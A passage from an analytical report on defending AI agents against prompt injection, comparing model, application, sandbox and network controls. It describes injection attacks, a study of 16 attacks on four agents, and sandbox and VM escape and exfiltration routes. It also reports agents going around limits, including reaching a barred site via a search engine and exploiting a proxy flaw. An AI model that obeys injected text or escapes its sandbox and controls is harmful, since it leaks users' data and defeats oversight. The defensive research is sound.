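Cisco, which sells network and endpoint security products, argues for protecting the whole network and every computer on it, not just the agent. Like David C, Cisco doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and advises companies to plan for what happens after an injection works. On the network, it recommends blocking outgoing traffic by default, separating AI systems from sensitive databases and refusing lookups of known malicious domains. On each computer, it recommends preventing unauthorised programs from running and watching for unusual behaviour.

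Cisco's main example is an attack on a fictional company. An attacker hides text in a supplier's web page, and the company's AI assistant later repeats it to an employee as a request to install a security update. The employee installs a legitimate remote-access tool that the attacker has configured, and the attacker spends ten days copying contracts and emails. Cisco concludes that any one of several controls, such as blocking newly registered domains, would have stopped the attack or contained it within hours.

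Cisco wrote the story, so it is not evidence of how often those controls work. The conclusion also depends on details an attacker could change. For instance, blocking newly registered domains would not stop a download from an older domain.

The story does show why a proxy around the agent is not always enough. The employee made the connection, as in the "yahoofinance" attack, so it would not have passed through a proxy that handled only the assistant's traffic. A filter for the whole computer or network might have detected it. That filter must allow everything the employee's browser needs, though, while a coding agent's proxy may need to allow only a few hosts. The shorter list protects better against an agent that sends data itself, but the wider filter can help when the agent persuades its user to act.

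Cisco benefits if companies decide that the upper layers are inadequate, and it gives no figures for its claim that researchers defeat new guardrails within weeks. However, it does not say that network controls can replace those layers, and organisations with different interests support its central argument. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from customers trusting their models, yet both build network limits into their coding agents.

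## Whether the boundaries hold when attacked

Sandboxes and network filters have bugs too. In OpenClaw, 39 of the 470 advisories concerned the container boundary. A sceptic can object that moving security out of the application only moves the bugs. A kernel rule works the same however an attacker words an injection, but it helps little if the attacker's code can bypass it.

In one laboratory study, researchers ran the same attacks on four agents with different protections. Most of the other evidence comes from escapes that researchers found in particular products and reported to the makers.

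### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In May 2026 Pirch and colleagues tested the most popular open-source agent on GitHub in each of four categories. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that runs without a sandbox by default. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw designed for security, and it runs tools in small sandboxes unless they come from a tool server. Nanobot is a minimal agent with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, puts OpenClaw in a container that limits its access to files and the network.

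The researchers kept the recommended settings wherever they could, because a typical user would run those. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but they turned it on because the documentation recommends it.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine that was reset before every test. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded events such as a write to a protected file, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's own account. All four agents used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

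In 11 of the 16 scenarios, an attacker connected to the agent through a messaging service asked it to do something harmful. In the other five, the attack came through a skill. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| What the attacker tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get injected commands or a downloaded program to run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
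| Reach the data of other users or skills, or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Break out of the sandbox to the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message a stranger or fetch any web page | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

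Four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because of missing features or other constraints. Leaving out a feature protects the user, but it isn't evidence that a sandbox works. Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, though fewer scenarios applied to IronClaw.

OpenClaw was not using a sandbox, so its result is weak evidence about how well sandboxes work. The third row is more informative, because it shows that the three agents with sandboxes stopped 13 of 15 attacks of a kind that always worked on OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues attribute the two successful attacks to minor mistakes. One let an attacker change IronClaw's settings, and the other revealed NemoClaw's system prompt.

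The researchers tested only direct attempts and deliberately left out complex chains of attacks. Nobody tried to exploit a kernel bug. The results are good evidence that a sandbox stops a misdirected agent from directly opening a forbidden file, but they do not show how well the sandbox would hold against an attacker who studies it.

### What the container around NemoClaw stopped

NemoClaw is the most useful case because it runs OpenClaw inside a container. The difference between their results is therefore mainly the effect of the container, although the tests also used different messaging services. The container stopped four of the five sandbox attacks. An attacker could no longer rewrite the agent's code, change its settings, read the keys stored in its environment or take a credential from the user's home folder. The container also blocked fetches from arbitrary web addresses.

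NemoClaw stopped none of the five attacks between users or skills. One user could read another's secret, replace it, or find out who else was using the agent. A skill could read another skill's saved data or overwrite the agent's memory. NemoClaw draws a single boundary around the whole agent, so all users and skills inside it share the same files and memory.

The container also let the agent message a stranger, because the agent needs access to its messaging service. Ten of the 11 successful attacks took place inside the boundary or used that permitted channel. The total therefore overstates NemoClaw's failures as a sandbox, although a leaked secret matters to the user wherever the leak happens.

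The three attacks between users matter less for a personal agent that only its owner can message, but the attacks between skills still matter because many owners install skills from strangers. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, which would add boundaries inside the agent.

### The same attacks with other models

Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. IronClaw's results hardly changed. With GPT-5.5, six attacks succeeded instead of seven. On OpenClaw, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five with GPT-5.5, and none of the five sandbox attacks worked.

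On that model, OpenClaw without a sandbox did slightly better than IronClaw with one. The comparison may be unfair to IronClaw, because the researchers adapted some prompts to the new models but limited that work on OpenClaw to save money. They conclude that the choice of model had a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results but understates the change in OpenClaw.

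A good model can refuse many of the crude requests that a sandbox blocks, but it may comply when a request is reworded. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first declined to reveal another user's secret, but a simple injection changed its answer.

### Files that a trusted program later runs

Over several months at the security company Pillar, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel found seven ways around the limits on four coding programs: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In most cases, the agent followed every rule of its sandbox, but a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on something the agent had written.

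Four of the seven fit this description exactly, three in Cursor and one in Antigravity. Besides source code, a project folder can hold settings that determine which programs the editor starts, instructions for the version-control system, and the interpreter that runs the project's Python code. Editors read many of these files automatically. In one of the Cursor cases, the agent altered the Python interpreter, and an extension running outside the sandbox started it while looking for interpreters to use, so the developer did not have to run the project.

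The other three had different causes:

- Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything that its policy did not forbid, and the policy missed some features of the operating system that could start programs outside the sandbox.
- Codex trusted a command because of its name, although some ways of using that command had harmful side effects. This was a fault in the application's filter.
- Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and has much wider access to the computer.

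Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven as fixed. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the faults hard to exploit. In July, Pillar's list showed no fix for either.

Pillar sells a product that watches for this kind of handover, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. The vendors confirmed that the faults are real. But the series does not count failed attempts, so it cannot show how hard these sandboxes are to escape.

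A patch that protects one more settings file can leave others exposed. Cohen and colleagues recommend running every helper program under the same limits as the agent, and asking the user before the agent creates or changes a file that can make another program run. Both measures address the whole class of fault, but asking the user brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts. NVIDIA's advice to sandbox the whole editor would have a similar effect to the first measure.

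### Network filters that let data out

A bug in Claude Code's egress control let sandboxed commands reach hosts the user had not allowed. The researcher Aonan Guan found it, according to VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*. Guan reported that it affected versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 and that version 2.1.90 fixed it. The filter and the software that made the connection interpreted the same host name differently, so the filter approved one destination and the connection went to another. OpenClaw's command filters failed for a similar reason when they read a command differently from the shell.

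Hosted sandboxes have had comparable failures. According to Unit 42, Amazon originally described the sandbox mode of AgentCore, its cloud service for agents, as providing "complete isolation with no external access". *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) showed that code in this sandbox could still send data out through DNS lookups.

A flaw in Vercel Sandbox, another cloud service for running untrusted code, is harder to repair. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR published the flaw in October. An agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact the attacker's server and pass data to it. The sandbox connected only to approved addresses, so its filter had nothing to block.

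AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel needed time to develop a patch. As of 13 October, AIR knew of no attack that had used the flaw but could not rule one out. This filter, unlike the one in Claude Code, read the address correctly.

An approved service can also have a bug. GitLab (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in a package proxy on its sandbox's allowlist. Nobody had injected instructions into those agents, but an attacker who controlled an agent could exploit the same kind of flaw.

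Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes other failures of this type, including an empty allowlist that permits everything instead of nothing. None of them requires the attacker to break the virtual machine.

### Flaws in the sandbox's own code

In April 2026, researchers at the data security company Cyera reported four flaws in OpenClaw, now known as Claw Chain, that an attacker could combine. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, two of them were in the code that gives OpenClaw access to files through OpenShell, an optional sandbox.

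That code checked whether a file's path was inside the permitted area, then opened the file in a separate step. An attacker who changed where the path led between the two steps could get OpenClaw to use a file elsewhere on the computer. One flaw allowed reading and the other writing. The writing flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could use it to change settings or plant a program that would remain after the session ended.

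The third flaw let a process gain the owner's rights just by claiming them, because OpenClaw did not verify the claim. The fourth was in the command filter and could expose access keys. An attacker who could already run code in the sandbox, perhaps after a prompt injection, could combine the first three to take over the agent and reach the host computer.

OpenClaw's developers published fixes on 23 April, a day after the report. The program now verifies where a path really leads and keeps hold of the file it has checked, so nobody can swap it. It also issues its own tokens to prove who the owner is. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists 2026.4.22 as the fixed version and reports that many users were still running older ones.

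The Next Web infers that copies of OpenClaw protected by NemoClaw were vulnerable too. This is plausible, but the article reports no test of it, and NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a container, which might have limited what an attacker could reach.

Claw Chain is a real sandbox failure, but it is weak evidence against limits that the kernel enforces. The faulty check on whether the path was permitted was in OpenClaw's code, not the kernel. A user would have had trouble knowing this, since the product simply offered a sandbox.

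Credential brokers, which are meant to protect real keys from theft, can also fail. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let an agent kit, a third-party add-on, send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. The attacker needed control of a kit that the developer had already approved, and could then redirect the keys through a malicious update, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

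### Kernel flaws and escapes from virtual machines

A flaw in the kernel can defeat a sandbox even when every policy is correct. In August 2026 Vercel (2026) invited researchers to look for such flaws, offering up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total over two weeks. Its sandbox runs the customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, with a network filter outside the virtual machine. Vercel assumed an attacker would have full control of the virtual machine's kernel.

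Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, describes how a team at the security company pwn.ai found a way through the boundary within three days. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, and the team did not need to find one in the hypervisor. It was the only finding in the challenge that Vercel rated critical.

In Vercel's live sandboxes, the team used the flaw to read some of the host's memory from inside a virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The team ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. Reading memory is still serious because a host's memory can contain keys and other customers' data.

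Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on 3 October, and Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) noted that fixing such a flaw was not up to Vercel alone. Vercel warned other affected providers. On 19 October, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Risky Bulletin* that Linux had patched the flaw, about two months after the team discovered it.

In another escape, researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to get a local agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, out of the Linux virtual machine it was running in on a Mac. The agent could then reach login keys and cloud credentials on the Mac itself, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Since the flaw was in Linux and the host was a Mac, it probably gave the attacker control inside the virtual machine, and something else must have connected that machine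 to the Mac. Accomplish AI advised restricting which folders the agent can access, which suggests that shared folders played a part.

Linux's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. Anthropic reportedly made Cowork run in the cloud by default, which protected most users from this attack. But SC Media UK reported in late July that people running it locally were still exposed. The kernel fix helps them only once it reaches the copy of Linux their agent uses.

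AI models can now look for such flaws. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents exploited kernel flaws to escape from virtual machines. In those tests, Firecracker contained the agents better than traditional virtual machines did, but not completely. Vercel's chief technology officer had earlier used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the company's sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the virtual machine's kernel, built a copy for testing and wrote a tool to search for bugs.

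### Whether a boundary is easier to defend than an application

Supporters of lower boundaries can accept all these failures and still argue that a boundary is easier to defend than the application. It can be much smaller. Many programs share it, so more people examine it and a single repair protects every program. Vercel made this last point when it said the fixes from its challenge would protect every workload on its platform.

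The argument about size depends on what counts as part of the boundary. Firecracker is small, but PwnEscape went through the host's networking code, which belongs to a kernel far larger than any of these agents. The risk comes from the part of that kernel an attacker can reach, which the people who configure it can make smaller. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, says that a kernel flaw called Copy Fail did not affect its service, and points to features it leaves out of its kernel. E2B has a commercial reason to say this, but leaving code out does prevent attackers from exploiting it.

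Sharing code is also risky, because one flaw in Linux can expose every service that depends on the flawed code. But the people best able to fix the flaw have a strong reason to do so quickly, and products do not need separate fixes. The developers of OpenClaw's message channels, by contrast, had to correct the same identity mistake 13 times.

Whether one repair is enough depends on the failure. One repair fixed the misread host name in Claude Code, and one fixed the two-step file check in OpenClaw. One is also enough for a kernel bug, once every affected computer has the new version. But Cursor needed separate repairs for three kinds of project file, each of which offered a way out of the same sandbox. Vercel cannot repair every approved server that might pass on data.

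The boundary also adds a step to the attack, as an allowlist does. The injection must misdirect the agent, and the agent's commands must then get past the boundary.

An attacker's chance of escaping the sandbox varies widely between users. On a fully updated computer, escape may require a kernel flaw that nobody has reported, so most criminals would have almost no chance. If the owner hasn't installed the patch for a published flaw, escape could be nearly certain. In the Pillar cases, the attacker could escape by giving the same misdirected agent further instructions, without a separate exploit. Someone who can write a successful injection could probably write those instructions too, so the sandbox added much less protection than an independent second barrier would have.

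The evidence supports using these boundaries, but not trusting every product that advertises one. They stop simple attempts that would succeed against an unprotected agent. Escaping a well-built virtual machine has required rare skill, though models have begun to supply some of it. The weakest point in the published cases is often the connection between the sandbox and something outside it, such as an editor, a background service, a shared folder or an approved server. A local coding agent usually has more of these connections than a cloud sandbox, because its user wants it to work with the tools already on the computer.

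### Tests that would settle the dispute

The published escapes show that boundaries can fail, but not how often they fail compared with applications. Researchers report the attacks that work but seldom say how many people tried or how long they spent. A product may have more published flaws only because more people have examined it.

A better test would give independent attackers an ordinary laptop with a local agent in its default configuration. They would start with control of the agent's commands and have a fixed time to reach a particular file or send it to their own server. They could study the sandbox and change their approach as often as they liked. The organisers would publish every attempt, including failures, and repeat the contest with the agent's sandbox turned off.

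The tests of 2026 each do part of this. Pirch and colleagues were independent and mostly tested default settings, but they used a fixed set of attacks. Vercel's challenge was open to adaptive attackers and produced an important result, but the company set the scope and judged the reports, and the product was a cloud service. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes an independent hacking contest in which one entrant could not get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex working in the time allowed, and another needed four bugs to escape a sandbox in a Microsoft product. One failure under a time limit is weak evidence that Codex is secure, but the same contest with many entrants could provide a useful success rate.

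The organisers would also have to repeat the test after vendors had fixed the flaws it found. If attackers kept escaping through new project files and background services, the sceptics would be right that sandboxing a coding agent only moves the bugs. The case for operating-system and network limits would be much stronger if, after a round or two of fixes, only attackers with a previously unknown kernel flaw could escape. Vendors would also need to publish how long their users take to install updates, because a test on fully patched laptops doesn't measure the risk to users who are three months behind.

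## What the boundaries cannot see, and what they cost

Even a sandbox that nobody can escape allows harmful actions if its policy permits them. The operating system cannot distinguish an invoice emailed to the accountant from one emailed to a thief, or an edit that repairs a program from one that adds a fault.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, call this problem the semantic gap. People state a policy in terms of what an action means, but the software has to enforce it on something more basic, such as a click or a network address. The paper's example is a rule that an agent may check out on Amazon only if the total is under 50 dollars. A browser agent clicks on screen positions, and the same position can hold a harmless link on one page and the purchase button on another. In an early experiment, the researchers barred an agent from navigating directly to a site, and it got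 there through a search engine.

Engineers can close part of the gap by giving the control more information. For example, a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic could read the recipient's address. But it could not determine whether the user wanted to write to that person, because that depends on what the user asked for and sometimes on things the user never said.

### Harm inside the permissions

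The simplest case is a message to the wrong person, which Pirch and colleagues got all four of the agents they tested to send.

An agent can also send data to an attacker through a permitted site. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes such an attack on Claude Cowork, which an outsider reported to the company. A file planted in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs in order to work.

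Anthropic concluded that a site on an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", since permission to reach the site includes permission to use everything it offers. It added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine. This fixes the flaw because the filter now checks whose account the agent is using as well as where the data is going. Anthropic could add this check because it runs both the agent and the service. Someone who allows other services, such as code hosting or file sharing, would need a similar check for each one.

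Bad code in the workspace is harder to stop. An agent that can write to a project can change its code even from inside a virtual machine, according to Anthropic's documentation. An attacker might ask the agent for a small change to how an online shop checks passwords. That change could pass every test and do no harm until the developer puts the shop online.

An agent can also delete important data using only the permissions it was given. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it destroys the records that investigators would need.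 A narrower policy would help in this case, and the agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs.

An injection can also do harm without any suspicious tool call. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the system returns a high score. The recruiter installed the system to return scores, so no file or network rule applies. An injection could also make a contract summary leave out an expensive clause.

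Logs may not reveal these harms. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator might notice that the request does not match what the user asked for, if they know what that was, but a program that searches for forbidden actions would find none.

A boundary does not depend on intent, which can also be an advantage. In February 2026, a researcher running a security exercise at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. It had little reason to be suspicious, because the instructions came from its own user. A rule against reading the credentials or an allowlist of destinations would still have stopped the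 theft. The 24 runs show that a model trying to follow its user's wishes can fail when an attacker has deceived the user, though they all used the same prompt and so do not show how often such deception works in general.

### CELLMATE and the meaning of web requests

Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE to narrow the gap for agents that use a browser. It applies its rules to the requests sent to a website's server, because those requests have a fixed meaning and clicks do not. Most clicks that change something on a website end in such a request. For example, one type of request to GitLab, a site for managing software projects, always adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or menu the agent used.

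1. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches each type of request to a named action, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order.
2. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies about those actions. One policy might allow the agent to view the cart, and another might allow an order up to a certain amount.
3. The user gives the agent a task. A language model selects the websites it needs and the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. This model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the policies but no web pages, so text on a page cannot influence it.
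4. The user confirms or corrects the selection, which then stays fixed for the task.
5. A browser extension checks each request from the agent's browser session and blocks any that the policies do not allow.

If the user asks the agent to check out only if the total is under 50 dollars, the extension needs the total to enforce that limit. On Amazon, the request to place an order doesn't include the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it until the agent places the order. The extension can also count orders, since otherwise an agent with a 50-dollar limit could place two 49-dollar orders.

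#### What the tests found

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement on GitLab with two harmless tasks, commenting on a bug report and upvoting one. They wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacks directly, as if an injection had already given the attacker full control of the agent. CELLMATE blocked all 12, which included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's login key.

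Every one of these attacks needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows that the filter works but does not measure what share of real attacks it would stop. Meng and colleagues left out the benchmark's Reddit attacks, most of which try to make the agent post phishing messages or harassment, because posting is a legitimate action and only the content is harmful. If a policy lets the agent comment on bug reports, CELLMATE does not check what the comment says.

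A separate test measured how well three models from 2025 selected policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right set of policies for 99 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 98 per cent and GPT-5.1 for 96 per cent. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right 81 to 97 per cent of the time.

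Some of the errors would make a task fail. One model, asked to create a list and rename it, allowed only the creation. Other errors, such as an unneeded permission for a task that created a code repository, would let an attacker do more. The user can correct either kind of error at the confirmation step, but only by reading the list of policies carefully.

#### What it leaves uncovered

CELLMATE does not track where data came from, so, unlike designs that do, it cannot block a permitted request on the grounds that a stranger's text caused it. It also does not interpret traffic over WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

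Its protection also depends on the websites. An incomplete or wrong sitemap leaves users as exposed as before to the actions it misses. Meng and colleagues argue that developers want to protect their users and already maintain similar files, such as the one that lists pages search engines should skip. This is plausible for a bank or a large shop, but a small site has less reason to do the work while few of its visitors use agents.

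CELLMATE also assumes that the agent works only inside web pages and cannot read local files or change the browser's settings. Many local agents can do both. An agent with a shell could contact a website without using the browser, so CELLMATE would also need an operating-system sandbox around the agent.

### What confinement costs

A limit that blocks an attacker can also block the user's work, as the lower completion rates with Flowsh showed. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents could complete under CELLMATE, but CELLMATE refuses any task that fails to name a website. An agent told to "buy a coffee maker" gets no permissions until the user adds "on Amazon".

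Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand. It covers 51 actions, while GitLab documents roughly 190 for its users. The sitemap needs revising whenever GitLab adds or changes an action. A file or network policy is shorter, but it also goes out of date when a project starts using a new supplier of code.

The delays are usually small compared with the wait for the model. Without CELLMATE, a series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds. With CELLMATE, it took 14.94 seconds when the sitemap had 100 entries and 16.02 seconds when it had 300, increases of 7 and 15 per cent.

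Isolation can also hide the agent from the security teams meant to protect it. Many companies run software that monitors each computer for signs of a break-in. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but acknowledges this is not the same as live monitoring.

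People loosen the limits because of these drawbacks, and so do agent makers. Cowork at first ran entirely inside its virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs, so a harmful one has much wider access than it would inside the virtual machine.

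Users loosen limits as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so some may be supervising it differently rather than less. But to interrupt at the right time, they have to notice when the agent goes wrong, which is hard if the harmful step looks like part of the task.

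Permissions that expire would limit this drift, but they suit recurring work badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body founded by AI developers, considers granting each permission only for the task that needs it and then revoking it. It notes that much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. For such jobs, the user would have to grant the same permissions each time or leave them in place.

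The strictest rules reduce an agent's usefulness the most. David C describes a rule similar to Biba's, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. The Record reports that one such proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Whether confinement buys autonomy

Supporters of sandboxes reply that limits can make an agent more useful, because the user no longer has to approve each step. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use.

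Anthropic did not publish how it measured this, and its own developers may work differently from its customers. Still, one would expect a large reduction, because commands that stay within the limits no longer need a prompt. Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue, so the user may read the remaining ones more carefully.

Anthropic now makes a broader version of this argument. It says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, but that such access is now routine and has made its developers more productive. It argues that better models make a failure less likely but wider access makes the worst failure more damaging, so engineers need to cap the damage, and that an agent can run unattended if the boundary is tight enough.

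The 84 per cent figure measures convenience, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts also give the developer fewer chances to refuse a bad change to the project, because the agent can edit files inside the boundary without asking. The loss may be small, since users approve nearly all prompts anyway, but for this kind of harm the sandbox gives the agent more freedom without giving the user more protection.

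How well this exchange works depends on what is inside the boundary. It suits a software project with a saved history, because the developer can review all the changes together and undo them. Mailboxes are a poor fit, since nobody can recall a message once a stranger has read it. A user could sensibly let an agent work unattended on the project and still require approval for every new email recipient.

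### Who should do what

Official and industry guidance agrees on most of the controls, including least privilege, isolation, logs and human approval for serious actions. It differs on how to divide the work and on which tasks to give an agent.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance from the five countries on 1 May. The guidance organizes its advice to developers, vendors and operators by stage of work, while the Frontier Model Forum gives each type of participant its own responsibilities.

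| Participant | The five countries' guidance | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build in human control, a separate identity for each agent and several overlapping defences | Anticipate how people will use the model, and defend it against injection and poisoned memory |
| Vendors and tool providers | Test agents against attacks, and check third-party components | Supply tools and software that others build into their agents |
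| Operators, or deployers | Start with low-risk tasks, isolate agents, monitor them and require approval for high-impact actions | Sandbox agents, limit their access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate |
| Users | No separate duties | Choose the tasks and the permissions, with help in understanding the risks |
| Websites and other outside services | No separate duties | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |

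The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The Frontier Model Forum gives more weight to the user's choices and accepts that users differ in skill and in willingness to take risks. It also warns that approvals which people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

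Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace the interim advice. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they can accept, then choose controls to match. The advice sets out four levels of network control, from no restrictions to no outside connection and a locally hosted model.

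The centre also says agents should always run in a sandbox, and named people should be responsible for what the agents do. Those people must be able to stop an agent at once, which may mean cutting its connections to the network and the model as well as closing the program. Turner adds that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when someone is there to intervene.

The US standards agency, NIST, is working on more detailed material. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on control overlays, sets of existing security controls adapted to a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents, systems of several agents and AI developers among the planned uses. A centre within NIST has also asked the industry which defences work in practice, and MeriTalk reports that the request mentioned patching and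 least privilege.

The five countries' guidance refers organisations to threat catalogues from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and its reading list includes OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. An organisation can use a catalogue to find risks it has overlooked, but it still has to decide who will deal with them.

Most of this guidance assumes an organisation with a security team. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home is both operator and user, and has nobody to watch the logs. That person can still give the agent its own account, keep its allowlist short and learn how to shut it down. Choosing which tasks to give the agent matters even more, because it does not depend on setting up any control correctly.

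#### When not to use an agent

The government agencies are much stricter than the industry about which tasks agents should do. In the five countries' guidance, they say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for a safer way to handle a repetitive task, or dropping it if it has little value. A personal agent that reads its owner's email and can use their accounts would not meet this standard.

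David C makes the same point about any system built on a language model: if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A good sandbox can reduce that risk enough to make a task acceptable, but not when the permissions the task needs also allow the worst outcome, as with an agent that must be able to pay any supplier from a company's main account.

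The Frontier Model Forum asks deployers to weigh security against usability and does not rule out using agents for sensitive work. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, organizations give up more by not using them, until adoption makes sense, provided that limits keep the possible damage acceptable. It applied that condition to its own products in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the possible damage too great. Companies that sell agents have an interest in permissive guidance, while security agencies have reason to be cautious because they are blamed for breaches and get little credit for the work agents save.

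### Five injected actions

Suppose a local agent handles a user's email and works on a software project. Its sandbox lets it edit the project but not read the folder that holds login keys. It can connect only to the mail server and a code-hosting site. An attacker then uses an injection to tell the agent to take each action in the table. "Yes" means a control without bugs would block the action however the attacker worded the injection. "Perhaps" means the result depends on a model's or a person's judgement, or on a rule the agent may get round.

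| Injected action | Model | Application | Operating system | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a login key to an unknown server | Perhaps | Perhaps, but a shell command may get round its rules | Yes, by refusing to open the key | Yes, by refusing the connection |
| Email the user's invoices to a stranger | Perhaps | Yes, if it controls all outgoing mail and allows only recipients the user has approved | No | No |
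| Upload the project to the attacker's account on the code-hosting site | Perhaps | Perhaps, if it tracks where the account details came from | No | Only if the proxy checks the account as well as the site |
| Add a subtle security flaw to the project | Perhaps | Perhaps, if someone reviews the change | No | No |
| Leave an expensive clause out of a contract summary | Perhaps | Perhaps, if a second model checks the contract | No | No |

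No layer reliably stops the last two. The operating system could make the project read-only, but then the agent could not do its job. A second model might detect the missing clause, or it might be manipulated by the same hidden text, so the user has to read any contract that matters.
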